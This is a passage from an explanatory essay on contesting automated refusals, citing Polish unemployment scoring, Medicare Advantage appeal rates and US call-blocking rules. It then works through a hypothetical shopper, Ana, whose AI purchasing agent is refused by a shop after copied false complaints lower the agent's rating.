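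In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. Clerks may have changed so few results because the software was nearly always right, or because they were short of time or reluctant to contradict it.

A reviewer therefore needs information that isn't already in the score, as well as the time and authority to act on it.

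Published appeal figures can show how often a second review changes a decision. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans mainly for older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. People appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed, or about 10 of every 100 refusals overall.

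Nearly one in ten of these refusals was reversed on appeal, and 88 in 100 were never appealed. Strong cases are probably more likely to go to appeal, so the four-in-five reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals. Many of the refusals may also have come from people rather than software. Fraud scorers and large websites could likewise publish their numbers of refusals, appeals and reversals at little cost. An independent body would have to decide at least some of the appeals, because a company could otherwise improve its figures by rejecting more of them.

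People can't review every request that machines refuse, because there are too many, but they can review the rules. US federal regulations (eCFR) require human oversight when a phone company blocks a pattern of calls without letting customers opt out. The company must establish that the pattern is very likely illegal before blocking it, and must stop once it knows that the calls are probably lawful. Similarly, a website could have an employee look at a sample of the people a new rule would block before turning the rule on.

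### Ana's refusal, link by link

Suppose Ana's agent tries to buy a $580 washing machine from a shop that refuses agents with low ratings. Her agent's rating is low because one client made a false complaint about it, and five other agents that had never used it repeated the complaint. Another customer of the same agent attacked the shop last week, and Ana's phone shares its internet address with 200 other people.

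If the registry required evidence of an interaction, the five copied complaints would not count. The original complaint might still count, since the client did hire the agent, but using a median score would keep it from lowering an otherwise good record. Neither change would require Ana to do anything.

An anonymous credential would correct the information the scorer passes to the shop, letting the shop tell Ana's requests apart from those of her 200 neighbours and the attacker without learning her name. This would work only if the company that runs her agent acts as an attester and the shop trusts its attestations.

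The shop could also let agents rated below its threshold make purchases up to a cap and ask their owners to confirm anything larger. Ana would get a message about the $580 purchase, tap "yes" and receive her receipt, and she might never learn that anything had been wrong.

If the shop refused Ana anyway, her agent would learn from a code like the phone companies' who had issued the score and where to complain. A reviewer who could see the individual ratings and the payments behind them would have a fair chance of spotting the copies. If the scorer kept to the phone industry's deadline, Ana would have an answer within two business days. Later, an audit might show that the shop refuses honest people far more often on shared connections than on ordinary ones, which would help her neighbours more than her.

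None of this would correct a false default in Ana's credit file, which she would still have to dispute with the bureau. And if the shop bans shopping agents altogether, as Amazon did with Muse, she will have to buy the washing machine herself.
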